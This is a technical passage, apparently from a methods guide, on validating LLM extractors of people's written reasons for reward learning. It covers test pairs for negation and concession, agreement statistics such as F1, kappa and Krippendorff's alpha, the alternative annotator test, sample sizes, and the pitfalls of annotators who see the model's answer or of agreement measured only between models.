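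A simple format also loses stated indifference. "I didn't care how fast it went" mentions speed but doesn't give it as a reason. *Large-Scale Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis with Reasoning-Infused LLMs* (2026) uses a prompt that labels an aspect "neutral" if the writer is indifferent to it, "mixed" if the writer likes some of it and dislikes the rest, and "unknown" if the text has no information about it. For a reward function, "neutral" is evidence that the aspect's weight is near zero, while "unknown" is almost no evidence about the weight.

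The feature list doesn't cover some reasons. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a system that tries to extend the list automatically. GPT-4o first checks whether the current features cover a person's correction. If they don't, it names a new feature and writes the code to measure it. It can then broaden features, so that "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" leads the robot to avoid all electronics. It can also remove features that seem irrelevant.

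In simulated tests, an older method that can only add features scored 1.00, the maximum, when the only problem was a missing feature, and 0.59 when an existing feature was too narrow. So adding features is not always enough, but FLEX's other two steps, broadening and removing features, are riskier when working from written reasons. Broadening a feature goes beyond what the person wrote, and removing one assumes that the person doesn't care about a feature they didn't mention.

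The first step is useful by itself because it makes "other" a decision that an evaluator can test. If GPT-4o wrongly marks a text as covered by the list, the reason disappears or ends up under the wrong feature, and if it wrongly marks a text as not covered, the designer gets a duplicate of a listed feature. An evaluator can measure how often each error happens by using texts with known answers, half of them about walls, noise or other things not on the list.

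Some unlisted reasons also need no new measurements. *Talking Back* (2025) notes that people's explanations can contain high-level terms that a system could derive from its existing inputs. For example, "hesitant" probably means the robot's speed kept changing, which a program can calculate from the speeds it already has. Researchers would first need to talk with the participants about what they meant by "creepy."

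When counting omissions, an evaluator should separate listed features that the extractor missed from unlisted reasons that it correctly recorded as "other". The reward model receives nothing in either case, but only the missed features are extractor errors.

### Five pairs of corridor texts

The best way to test direction is with pairs of texts that differ by a few words. The invented examples below are all about speed, where the extractor can't do well by guessing the usual preference. Each text explains why someone preferred a clip, and "it" refers to the robot in that clip unless the text leaves the referent unclear.

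| Wording | First text and expected output | Second text and expected output |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | "It was slow near the people." Speed, positive, low | "It wasn't slow near the people." Speed, positive, high |
| Concession | "It was slow and it kept away from everyone." Speed, positive, low; distance to human, positive, high | "It was slow but it kept away from everyone." Speed, negative, low; distance to human, positive, high |
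| Comparison | "It was faster than the other one." Preferred clip: speed, positive, high | "The other one was faster than it." Rejected clip: speed, negative, high |
| Hedge | "The other one was too fast." Rejected clip: speed, negative, high | "I think the other one was maybe a bit too fast." The same |
| Unclear referent | "The one I picked was faster." Preferred clip: speed, positive, high | "One of them was faster." Speed, direction unclear |

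Two of these outputs require additions to the corridor specification. The extractor has to report drawbacks as well as reasons, since "slow but" shows that the participant would have liked more speed. It also needs an "unclear" option, or it will have to guess which robot "one of them" refers to.

For the negation, concession, comparison and unclear referent, the direction for speed should change between the two texts. For the hedge it should stay the same. The test therefore gives two scores:

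- **Missed changes:** the share of pairs in which the direction should change but doesn't.
- **Wrong changes:** the share of pairs in which the direction should stay the same but doesn't.

Both scores should include only pairs whose first text the extractor read correctly, as in Yoon and colleagues' test. If the extractor drops speed from the second text, the evaluator should count that separately as an omission.

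*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026), an audit of how models respond to negation in moral dilemmas, makes a similar distinction between changing too little and changing too much. It also found that in 13% of the human-coded responses, the reasoning contradicted the stated decision. An evaluator should therefore score the extractor's labels and ignore any accompanying explanation.

Five pairs are enough to illustrate the idea, but a real test needs dozens for each type of wording, including many in which nothing should change. CondaQA, a 2022 benchmark described in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026), is a good example to follow. For each passage containing a negation, it includes a paraphrase, a version without the negation and a version in which the negation applies to something else. In the corridor example, the last version could change "It didn't speed up near people"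 to "It sped up, but not near people".

Evaluators can also start from real texts. For *Reasoning Beyond Labels*, GPT-4 rewrote WhatsApp messages with the opposite sentiment while keeping their informal style, and human annotators helped check whether the results were plausible. With corridor texts, two people should agree on the expected output before a pair enters the test. The evaluator should again run the first text of each pair twice to allow for chance variation in the output.

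The two scores matter because extractors with the same overall accuracy can fail in opposite ways. Suppose a test has 100 pairs in which the direction should change and 100 in which it shouldn't. Extractor A misses 30 of the changes and reports a change in 2 of the pairs that shouldn't have one, while extractor B misses 6 and wrongly reports 26. Both get 168 of the 200 pairs right, or 84%.

Which one is better depends on how participants write. If 20 texts in a study contain a negation or concession that reverses the direction and 80 contain only harmless hedges, A would misread about 8 of the 100 and B about 22. With 80 reversals and 20 harmless hedges, A would misread about 24 and B about 10. Counting both kinds in a sample of the real texts can help researchers choose between A and B.

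## Calculating agreement with human annotators

Two evaluators can score the same extractor on the same 100 texts, against the same human labels, and one can report 60% agreement while the other reports 96%. Both are correct because they counted different things. Anyone who publishes or relies on an agreement figure therefore needs to know what was counted.

### What counts as one case

The first decision is what to treat as a single case. If the case is a whole text, the extractor is right only when it reports exactly the features the annotator marked. If it is a text-feature pair, 100 corridor texts and three features make 300 cases, each a yes-or-no judgment of whether the feature is a reason in that text. If it is a full triple, the extractor must get the feature, sentiment and magnitude all right.

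Suppose a participant praises the robot's slow pace and its distance from people, and the extractor returns only "speed, positive, low". The extractor scores 0 out of 1 if we count whole texts, 2 out of 3 if we count text-feature pairs, and 1 out of 2 if we count triples. The two correct pairs are the one for speed and the one for the goal, which the participant didn't mention and the extractor correctly left out.

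Pairs are the best starting point because they show which features cause trouble. The codebook's "may report" features stay out of the counts.

### One table, many scores

In this invented example, an extractor and one annotator have each labelled 100 texts for three features.

| | Annotator marked the feature | Annotator did not |
|---|---|---|
| Extractor reported it | 80 | 30 |
| Extractor did not | 10 | 180 |

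The usual scores all come from these four numbers:

- Accuracy is the share of all pairs on which the two agree: (80 + 180) / 300 = 86.7%.
- Precision is the share of reported features that the annotator also marked: 80 / 110 = 72.7%.
- Recall is the share of the annotator's features that the extractor found: 80 / 90 = 88.9%.
- F1 combines precision and recall: 2 × 80 / (2 × 80 + 30 + 10) = 0.80.

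Cohen's kappa takes accuracy and subtracts the agreement expected by chance. The extractor reported a feature in 36.7% of pairs and the annotator marked one in 30%. If both had scattered their marks at random at those rates, they would both have marked 11.0% of pairs and both have left 44.3% blank, so they would have agreed on 55.3%. Then:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.867 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553) = 0.70

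The 30 surplus features give two different "false positive rates", depending on the denominator. They are 27.3% (30/110) of everything the extractor reported, but 14.3% (30/210) of the pairs in which the annotator saw no reason. PREDILECT's 11.54% is ambiguous in the same way.

The table can't show how many texts the extractor got entirely right. That share is 60% if the 40 errors fall in 40 different texts, but 86% if they cluster three to a text.

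It also hides differences between features. The same 300 pairs could split up like this:

| Feature | Both | Extractor only | Annotator only | Neither | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to human | 50 | 5 | 5 | 40 | 90% | 91% | 91% | 0.80 |
| Speed | 28 | 5 | 4 | 63 | 91% | 85% | 88% | 0.79 |
| Distance to goal | 2 | 20 | 1 | 77 | 79% | 9% | 67% | 0.11 |

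This extractor identifies two features well, but 20 of its 22 reports of the third, the goal, are wrong. This is what would happen if it copied the goal from a task description in its prompt. The pooled F1 of 0.80 hides the problem, and even the accuracy for the goal looks tolerable at 79%. The average of the three features' separate F1 scores (0.91, 0.86 and 0.16) is 0.64, which is low enough to indicate a problem, and the counts for each feature show that it is the incorrect goal reports.

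### Features that nobody mentions

Now suppose the designers add seven features to the list, such as the robot's colour and motor noise, and neither the extractor nor the annotator marks any of them. The number of pairs rises from 300 to 1,000, and all 700 new pairs go into the "neither" cell.

| | 3 features | 10 features |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.7% | 96.0% |
| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Surplus features / absent features | 14.3% | 3.3% |
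| Precision | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| Recall | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The extractor returned the same output both times, but accuracy rose by more than nine points because the designers wrote a longer list. Accuracy is therefore close to useless for long lists, where most features are absent from most texts, and it can't be used to compare studies whose lists differ in length.

Kappa is supposed to protect against easy agreement, but here it rises too. Writing a, b, c and d for "both", "extractor only", "annotator only" and "neither" shows why:

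kappa = 2(ad − bc) / [(a + b)(b + d) + (a + c)(c + d)]

As d grows, the terms without d become negligible, and kappa approaches 2a / (2a + b + c), which is F1. In the example, adding unused features raises kappa from 0.70 to 0.78, and it would approach 0.80 if the designers kept adding them.

Hripcsak and Rothschild argued for F1 in 2005 for information retrieval, where the number of irrelevant items that both labellers passed over is unknown. Reason extraction has the same problem whenever the extractor may name features itself. A participant could have mentioned any number of other features, so accuracy and kappa have no definite value, while F1 does. F1 also stays the same if the annotator and the extractor switch roles, because precision and recall swap values. It therefore also works for two human labellers when neither is the reference.

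An agreement score can include themes that neither the person nor the model mentioned, without anyone noticing. *HEART* (2026), a benchmark of emotional support conversations, compared the reasons that people and language models gave for preferring one reply to another. When they preferred the same reply, they "co-mentioned or co-omitted" the same themes in 68% of cases. Because that figure counts shared omissions as agreement, it would rise if the researchers added themes that seldom occur, and it doesn't measure how often a model gave a person's reason.

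F1 doesn't count correct "none" answers, so an evaluator should also report the share of texts without reasons for which the extractor returns "none".

### When a feature is rare

Kappa also depends on how common a feature is among the texts. If an extractor always finds 90% of the reasons that are present and wrongly reports 10% of those that are absent, its accuracy is 90% for every feature, but its other scores, including kappa, fall as the feature becomes rarer.

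| Texts that give the feature as a reason | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 90% | 90% | 50% | 0.59 |
| 2% | 90% | 90% | 16% | 0.24 |

For the rarest feature, an extractor that never reported anything would have 98% accuracy, so the actual extractor's 90% looks poor in comparison. Kappa accounts for this by giving little weight to agreement on easy absences.

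Extra absences raised kappa in the previous example because the seven unused features added 700 correct answers and no mistakes. Here the extractor errs on a tenth of the absences, so the more absences there are, the more false reports it makes for each true one.

A precision of 16% is a real problem for anyone who trains a reward on the extractor's reports, even though people sometimes treat a low kappa for a rare feature as a statistical artefact. The low kappa doesn't show that the extractor has higher error rates on this feature than on others. A kappa of 0.59 can come from low error rates on a rare feature or high error rates on a common one, so readers need the four counts to interpret it. Kappa is undefined for a feature that neither side ever marks, because the formula gives 0 / 0.

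### Comparing whole sets of features

A single score for each text, with partial credit, is sometimes useful. The *Jaccard index* divides the number of features that both sides reported by the number that either reported. In 2006 Rebecca Passonneau published a stricter variant called MASI ("measuring agreement on set-valued items"). It multiplies the Jaccard index by 1 if the two sets of features are identical, by 2/3 if one contains the other, by 1/3 if they overlap but neither contains the other, and by 0 if they have nothing in common.

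Suppose the annotator marked speed and distance to human:

| Extractor's set | Jaccard | MASI |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, distance to human | 1 | 1 |
| Speed, distance to human, distance to goal | 2/3 | 4/9 |
| Speed | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Speed, distance to goal | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| Distance to goal | 0 | 0 |

MASI assigns less disagreement to two labellers when one's reasons are a subset of the other's than when each names a reason the other doesn't. This suits comparing people better than evaluating an extractor, because the multiplier is 2/3 whether the extractor left out a reason or invented one, and those errors can harm the reward by very different amounts.

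Both measures also need a rule for empty sets. If neither side reports a feature, the Jaccard index is 0 / 0. Most people count that as 1, so a study with many texts like "It was just better" gets a higher average. It's cleaner to score those texts separately.

The four kinds of score can differ widely for the same output. *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (Pandey and Jajoo, 2026) found this with explanations of why people would or wouldn't buy a sunscreen. The study used seven reasons, such as price and trust in the product's claims, and marked each as a point in favour, a point against or absent. On 30 difficult cases, a language model had a recall of 0.625, a precision of 0.210 and an average Jaccard index of 0.203, and it never reproduced a whole set. Nearly four in five of the reasons it gave were wrong, so it was a worse extractor than its recall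 alone would suggest.

This model predicted each person's reasons from their background and the product description, without access to their written answers, so it wasn't an extractor. Pandey and Jajoo compare its predictions with "human" reasons, but other language models had extracted those from the written answers. A small model coded all the answers, and a larger one recoded the cases that looked unreliable. High agreement in such a study would show that one model's output matches another's, so it's worth checking whether people or models produced the labels before interpreting any agreement figure.

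### Several annotators and missing labels

Cohen's kappa compares exactly two labellers who have both labelled everything. Studies often have more, and some of them skip texts or leave early. *Krippendorff's alpha* handles both situations. It compares how often labels for the same text differ with how often labels would differ if they had nothing to do with the text:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

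Alpha is 1 if labellers never disagree about a text and 0 if they disagree as often as chance predicts. Here three people have judged whether speed is a reason in four texts, with two labels missing:

| Text | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | – |
| 3 | No | No | No |
| 4 | No | – | No |

There are ten labels, four "yes" and six "no". Only the two labels for text 2 conflict, so the observed disagreement is 2 / 10 = 0.20. (In general, each conflicting pair counts for less in texts with more labels, so that every label carries the same weight.) The expected disagreement is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the ten differ. Of the 45 possible pairs, 4 × 6 = 24 consist of a "yes" and a "no", so the expected disagreement is 24 / 45 = 0.53. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.20 / (24 / 45) = 0.63. If a fifth text had a label from only one person,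 the calculation would ignore it, since there would be no second label to compare it with.

The calculation needs a rule for how much two labels differ. In the example, the difference is 0 for the same label and 1 for different ones, but values in between are also possible. Using 1 − MASI as the difference lets alpha compare whole sets of features, as Passonneau intended. An evaluator could also set the difference to 0.5 for two triples with the same feature but opposite sentiments.

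Like kappa, alpha is sensitive to rare labels, because its expected disagreement depends on how common each label is. As with kappa, reports should include a separate value for each feature.

### Sentiment, given the feature and overall

An extractor can only get the sentiment right for a feature it has found, so there are two ways to score sentiment. The *conditional* score measures how often the sentiment is right among features that both the extractor and the annotator reported. The *end-to-end* score counts features with the wrong sentiment, omitted features and invented features as errors.

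Extractor A, from the main table, shares 80 features with the annotator and has the right sentiment for 72 of them. Extractor B reports only 42 features. The annotator also marked 40 of these, and Extractor B has the right sentiment for 39 of those 40.

| | Extractor A | Extractor B |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment right, given a shared feature | 72 / 80 = 90% | 39 / 40 = 98% |
| End-to-end precision | 72 / 110 = 65% | 39 / 42 = 93% |
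| End-to-end recall | 72 / 90 = 80% | 39 / 90 = 43% |
| End-to-end F1 | 0.72 | 0.59 |

B has the higher conditional score, but its sentiment judgments are scored only on easy texts, since it reports nothing for the hard ones. End to end, B produces 39 usable reasons and A produces 72. Whether A is the better choice depends on how much damage its 38 faulty reports do.

The conditional score is still useful because it helps locate the source of errors. If A's end-to-end results are poor but its conditional score is 90%, most of the errors come from choosing features, and a clearer definition of "positive" won't fix them. PREDILECT's figures for sentiment contain both kinds of score: about 87% for the features that GPT-4 and the labeller both identified, and 77.14% when missed features count as errors.

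A conditional score needs to be compared with the score from always giving the most common answer. People who explain a choice mostly praise the option they chose. If 72 of the 80 shared features have a positive sentiment, an extractor that always returns "positive" scores 90%, but its kappa is 0. Magnitude and direction need the same pair of scores and the same check.

### People as the baseline

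Whether an F1 of 0.80 is good enough depends on how well people agree with each other on the same texts. Rules of thumb, such as calling a kappa above 0.6 "substantial", don't account for how hard the texts are. An F1 of 0.80 is poor if two careful people reach 0.95. If they reach 0.78, the extractor agrees with people as well as they agree with each other, and a better prompt may not raise the score much.

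*HEART* compared model-human agreement with agreement among humans. Three language models judged which of two replies to a distressed person was more supportive. Over 1,125 comparisons, they agreed with human judges 78.7% of the time on average, and the human judges agreed with one another 79.5% of the time. Agreement between models and people fell to 61.3% on ambiguous pairs, where neither the people nor the models had a clear favourite. Because average agreement can match the human baseline while agreement on difficult cases is not far above chance, an evaluator of written reasons should report results for explicit and vague texts separately. The models also agreed with one another more (85.9%) than with people, so checking one model against another would have overstated its agreement with people.

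Agreement should be calculated the same way for the extractor as for the human annotators. A common mistake is to score the extractor against the annotators' majority vote and then compare that score with the agreement between pairs of annotators. Suppose three annotators and an extractor each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. Two annotators agree 82% of the time. But the majority vote is correct 97% of the time, because two correct annotators outvote one who is wrong, so the extractor agrees with it 88% of the time. The extractor then appears six points better than the annotators, even though it is equally accurate.

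A fair way to compare the extractor with human annotators is to score it against each annotator and average the results. Another option is to leave one annotator out and check whether that person or the extractor agrees more with the others.

### The alternative annotator test, step by step

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) turned that second comparison into a statistical test in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. The test is meant to justify using a language model's labels in place of another human annotator's, and it requires at least three annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 texts.

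1. The annotators and the model label the same texts.
2. The evaluator leaves out one annotator and, for each text, calculates what share of the remaining annotators gave the same label as the model, and what share gave the same label as the person left out.
3. Whichever of the two has the higher share wins the text. If the shares are equal, both count as winning.
4. The evaluator calculates the proportion of texts won by the model (ρ_f) and by the person (ρ_h).
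5. A one-sided t-test checks whether ρ_f is greater than ρ_h − ε. The allowance ε reflects the fact that a model is cheaper than a person, so a slightly worse model may still be worth using. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 if the annotators are experts, 0.15 if they are trained and 0.1 if they are crowdworkers.
6. The evaluator repeats steps 2 to 5 for every annotator, and corrects the results for having run several related tests.
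7. The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators in this sense.

In the following invented example, three trained annotators and an extractor labelled speed in 100 texts as "slower is better", "faster is better" or "not a reason".

| Left out | Extractor closer | Equal | Person closer | ρ_f | ρ_h | p if ε = 0.15 | p if ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 80 | 12 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.008 | 0.09 |
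| Ben | 11 | 78 | 11 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.018 |
| Chloe | 7 | 78 | 15 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.33 |

For Ana, the gap ρ_h − ρ_f is 0.04. Each text contributes 1 to this average if Ana was closer, −1 if the extractor was and 0 if they were equal, which gives a standard deviation of 0.448. The test statistic is

t = (0.04 − 0.15) / (0.448 / √100) = −2.46

and the p-value is 0.008. The correction, known as the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, sorts the three p-values and compares them with 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. With ε at 0.15, the values for Ben and Ana fall below their limits and Chloe's doesn't. The extractor beats two of three people and passes. With ε at 0.10, it beats nobody.

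The average of the three ρ_f values is 0.87. Calderon and colleagues call this the *average advantage probability*, the chance that the model does at least as well as a randomly chosen annotator on a text. They recommend it for comparing models. It doesn't depend on ε, but it counts all ties in the model's favor.

The test can also handle sets of features if step 2 uses the average similarity between two outputs instead of exact matches. The Jaccard index can measure this similarity.

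The most relevant of the paper's ten datasets contains restaurant reviews in which crowdworkers marked the sentiment towards food, service, noise and ambiance as positive, negative or unknown. These labels resemble a feature list with a sentiment slot. GPT-4o matched the majority on 90% of items and beat nine of the ten annotators, with ε at 0.1. Five of the six models passed. Mistral-7B, a small open model, matched the majority on 78% and beat only one annotator. These models date from 2024, and reviewers describe their meals more explicitly than most people explain a choice between two robots. On two other datasets, none of the six models passed without examples in the prompt, so models that do well on reviews still need to be tested on written reasons.

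### Where the test can mislead

Many results depend on the allowance ε, as in the example. When Calderon and colleagues varied it, almost every model passed on almost every dataset with ε above 0.3, and almost none passed with ε below 0.05. Evaluators should therefore choose ε before they see the results. The lower price of a model's labels justifies the allowance in a large survey, where a few more errors may average out. It may not justify the allowance if a robot learns something false about one person from each error.

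Ties cause a more serious problem for rare features. Suppose all three annotators agree that 5 of 100 texts give the goal as a reason, and the extractor never reports the goal. It ties with each annotator on 95 texts and loses on 5, so the gap is 0.05. Even with ε at 0.1, the p-value is 0.012 for each annotator, and the extractor counts as beating all three even though its recall is zero.

Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this flaw. In one of their datasets, experts gave 89% of summaries the top score for consistency, so a model that always gave the top score would pass. They fix this by weighting each text by how rare its majority label is, so that every label has the same total influence. In the goal example, each of the five texts then counts for 20 and each of the others for about 1.05. The extractor's winning proportion falls to 0.5, against 1.0 for the annotators, so the extractor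 fails. Most features in a long list are rare, so an evaluator of written reasons should use the weighted version and test each feature separately. However, the few texts with a rare label then carry half of the weight, which makes the result less certain.

Weak annotators can also make the test easier to pass. In the paper's simulations, a model needed fewer texts to pass when the annotators it was compared with made more mistakes. But if annotators disagree a lot, the comparisons become so noisy that even a good model may fail. The result therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports how well the annotators agreed with each other.

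Another limitation is that the evaluator has to know who labelled what, and each person should have labelled at least 30 texts. Crowdsourced data often doesn't meet these conditions. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 of its 20 datasets didn't meet the requirements of the existing tests. It describes the older test as requiring the same annotators for every item. This slightly overstates the requirement, since the ten restaurant annotators each labelled only some of the reviews.

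Their alternative test doesn't track which annotator gave each label. A program repeatedly draws a random sample of texts, with three human labels for each, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha before and after replacing one of each text's three labels with the model's. The model passes if, in at least 95% of the samples, the replacement lowers alpha by no more than a tenth of the human disagreement (1 minus the human alpha). For example, if the human alpha is 0.70, alpha with the model's labels can be as low as 0.67.

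In simulations with known right answers, this test accepted more of the models that were better than the annotators, while wrongly accepting worse ones at the same rate. Three of the six authors also wrote the earlier paper, and they designed both the new test and the simulations in which it did better, so an independent comparison would help. They also tried 18 models on real data, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra. Even with the best of up to five prompting methods for each model, only 95 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed. Whether a model passed depended more on the dataset than on the model or the prompt. About 100 texts were often enough, though yes-or-no labels, such as those in a relevance mask, need more.

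The new test becomes easier to pass as human agreement falls, because its margin grows. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once the human alpha dropped below 0.1. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when alpha is below 0.2.

Neither test can detect a mistake that the model shares with the annotators, such as the same misreading of "calmer", which only the writers can identify. Both tests also treat an invented reason and an omission as equally bad unless the evaluator changes the scoring. A pass therefore supports using the extractor instead of one more annotator, but a designer still needs the extractor's precision and recall to judge how its errors will affect the reward.

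## Judging how much a validation result shows

A designer who needs an extractor's precision and recall often has to rely on someone else's published validation. The figures may come from a few dozen texts, from annotators who had already seen the model's answer, or from other models with no person involved. A careful reader can usually tell which of these applies, sometimes from the percentages alone.

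### The counts behind PREDILECT's percentages

Holk and colleagues give six percentages for GPT-4's reading of the corridor texts but no counts. It would take at least 35 cases to produce all three accuracies. The table shows the smallest matching count for each figure, with a 95% interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that count.

| Figure | Published | Smallest matching count | 95% interval |
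|---|---|---|---|
| Feature accuracy | 85.71% | 30 of 35 | 71–94% |
| Sentiment accuracy | 77.14% | 27 of 35 | 61–88% |
| Magnitude accuracy | 80% | 28 of 35 | 64–90% |
| Invented features | 11.54% | 3 of 26 | 4–29% |
| Sentiment disagreements | 13.04% | 3 of 23 | 5–32% |
| Magnitude disagreements | 8% | 2 of 25 | 2–25% |

These counts are inferred, and larger multiples such as 60 of 70 would match equally well, but the counts here are consistent with each other. If GPT-4 reported 26 features and invented 3, the labeller also found the other 23, which is the number the sentiment figure requires. Subtracting three sentiment errors from the 30 correct cases leaves 27, and subtracting two magnitude errors from the same 30 leaves 28. The 11.54% is therefore probably a share of the features GPT-4 reported, though the paper's wording leaves this open. The 8% fits less well, because two magnitude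 errors among 23 shared features would be 8.7%. Someone may have dropped the decimals or used a different denominator.

The intervals come from Wilson's formula. For a rate p in n cases, with z = 1.96, it is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The simpler textbook version, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly for small counts. For 3 of 26 it would start below zero.

If the counts are right, GPT-4 may have invented anywhere from 4% to more than 25% of the features. Doubling every count would only narrow that range to 5–23%. The participants wrote roughly 210 texts, so a larger check was possible.

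The interval also accounts only for chance in which texts were sampled, not for mistakes by the single labeller. The paper reports no measure of agreement between labellers. If a second person had accepted two of the three features judged to be invented, the rate would have fallen from 11.5% to 3.8%. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) lists three possible causes when a model and a human label differ: the model is wrong, the person is wrong, or the text and the coding rule allow several readings. Labels from one person aren't enough to tell which cause applies.

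### How many texts are enough

Suppose an evaluator expects about 10% of reported features to be invented and wants to know the rate to within 3 percentage points. The usual calculation is

n = z² p(1 − p) / d² = 1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.03² ≈ 385

where d is the margin. A margin of 5 points needs only 139 cases, while a margin of 2 points needs 865.

The rate is a share of reported features, so the 385 cases are reported features rather than texts. If an extractor reports 110 features per 100 texts, the evaluator needs about 350 texts. To estimate omissions with the same precision, the evaluator has to count the features that the annotators found, which may require a different number of texts.

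Even if a check finds no errors in n cases, the true error rate could, as a rule of thumb, be as high as about 3/n. For example, if an annotator finds nothing wrong with 50 reported features, up to about 6% of all the features the extractor reports could still have no basis in the text.

### Many texts from one writer

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is unlikely when one person writes many texts. If someone always writes "smooth" to mean "slow", the extractor will probably misread them the same way every time, so twenty texts from that person provide less evidence about the extractor than one text from each of twenty people.

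Statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per person and ρ measures how similar the errors within one person's texts are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent cases. The table assumes ρ is 0.1 and the extractor reports 1.1 features per text.

| Writers | Texts each | Reported features | Design effect | Worth |
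|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 1 | 385 | 1.01 | 381 |
| 70 | 10 | 770 | 2.0 | 385 |
| 20 | 20 | 440 | 3.1 | 142 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,200 | 11.9 | 185 |

PREDILECT had 20 writers. If ρ is 0.1, even an unlimited number of texts from 20 people would be equivalent to at most 200 independent cases (20/0.1), so the evaluator would have to recruit more people to reach 385. The value of 0.1 is only a guess, and a pilot study would give a better estimate.

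An evaluator who already has clustered data can calculate the interval by resampling. A program draws writers at random, with repeats allowed, takes all the texts of each writer it draws, and recalculates the error rate. It repeats this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results is the interval.

### Approving an answer and labelling a text

In *PersonaFactor*, Su, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked a language model why a response would suit a particular user, given that user's history and request. Nobody had written a reason, so the model had to infer one. Two graduate students checked 200 of its outputs. They counted an output as valid if its explanations were coherent and supported by the evidence, and if the model had applied psychological theories correctly. They judged 98% of the outputs valid, with a kappa of 0.85.

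The test was strict in some ways, because an output contained almost three explanations on average and one bad explanation was enough to fail it. The sample was also reasonably large, and 196 of 200 gives an interval of 95–99%. The kappa is less certain, because so few outputs failed that a single disagreement can change it a lot. If both students had failed the same three outputs and one student had failed a fourth, kappa would be about 0.85. One more disagreement would lower it to 0.74.

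But the students were judging answers they could see, which is easier than finding the answers themselves. If one extractor maps "It was calmer around the people" to speed and another maps it to distance, an annotator could reasonably approve both. If this happened with every remark, both extractors would score 100% without ever agreeing with each other. Annotators who only approve or reject the answers they are shown also notice few of the features those answers leave out.

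In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how much seeing a suggested answer influences people's own answers. They recruited 410 crowdworkers to choose themes, such as vaccine hesitancy, for excerpts from community conversations. Some saw only the excerpt, while others also saw themes suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

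The suggestions moved people's labels towards the model's. When Schroeder and colleagues used the assisted labels as the reference, the model's measured performance rose significantly, even though its output had not changed.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this. People who saw suggestions failed the comprehension questions about as often as those who didn't, and they felt more confident. They also took longer on the main set of excerpts, averaging 66 to 91 seconds per label compared with 54 seconds without suggestions, although they also had to rate the suggestions. The task was subjective, and people working alone agreed only poorly to moderately. Suggestions would presumably have less influence on a concrete description like "moved at a slower pace" than on a subjective one like "calmer".

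Su and colleagues also checked inferred reasons against the reasons users gave. They took 1,000 conversations in which the user had stated the reason behind a message, and had a model infer that reason from the conversation alone. A second model judged that 60.9% of the inferences captured the core of what the user had said. The first check used different data and a different task, so the gap between 98% and 60.9% doesn't measure the effect of approval. It does show why finding that the evidence supports an explanation is a weaker result than finding that the explanation was the person's reason.

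*PALMs* (Dey, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that is given the response a person chose and then writes explanations for the choice. The paper describes these explanations as plausible rather than as ground truth, and a high approval rate would be good evidence for that weaker claim.

Annotators can still benefit from seeing the model's answer after they have labelled blind. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a study in which annotators saw the model's output only after recording their own judgement. The output sometimes included details people had overlooked, such as an Italian speaker's remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian. Evaluators who copy this design should keep both sets of labels and report the score against the blind ones as well as any corrections.

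### When only models agree

In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) asked people which of three AI advisors they preferred and why. Claude Opus 5.5 read all 95 explanations and wrote a codebook with 14 codes. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.5 then applied the codebook separately, without knowing which advisor each person had picked. A code counted if at least two models assigned it. Agreement between the models, measured by kappa, was 0.96. Park and colleagues report no human coder for this step.

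The 0.96 shows that the three models applied the codebook consistently, but not that a person would have read the explanations the same way. Models learn from much of the same text and can share habits, such as treating every named object as a reason. If all three mistook "on its way to the star" for a reason, they would agree and all be wrong. One of the models had also written the definitions, and another came from the same company.

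In the same paper, a model and people disagreed about reasons. Park and colleagues prepared pairs of replies that gave the same advice for different reasons. GPT-4.1-mini rated how clearly the two replies emphasised different values, from 1 to 5, and the researchers kept only dilemmas whose pairs scored at least 4. When people rated how different the reasons in such pairs were, the average was 3.02, and only 24% of their ratings were 4 or 5. The two questions were worded slightly differently, but a check that used only the model would have missed the clear gap between its ratings and people's.

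People identified the intended value in 94% of single replies, so they and the model agreed on what each reply said but not on how different two replies were. A successful check on one question doesn't show that a check on a related question would also succeed.

Models can agree with each other more than people do. In *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how language models behave when users pressure them, six models coded the same transcripts with an agreement of 0.66, while three people reached 0.46. The human figure rose to 0.79 after adjudication, but this mostly measured how consistently one person had settled the disagreements. A reader who saw only that figure would greatly overestimate how clear the codes were.

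Models can also agree with each other less than people do. In *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026), this happened on all six features of rituals that they coded. One small model, Llama 3.2 Instruct, marked features as present in nearly every text and agreed with the others barely more than by chance. Low agreement between models is therefore a useful warning that at least one is unreliable, but high agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

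### A small extractor with a larger checker

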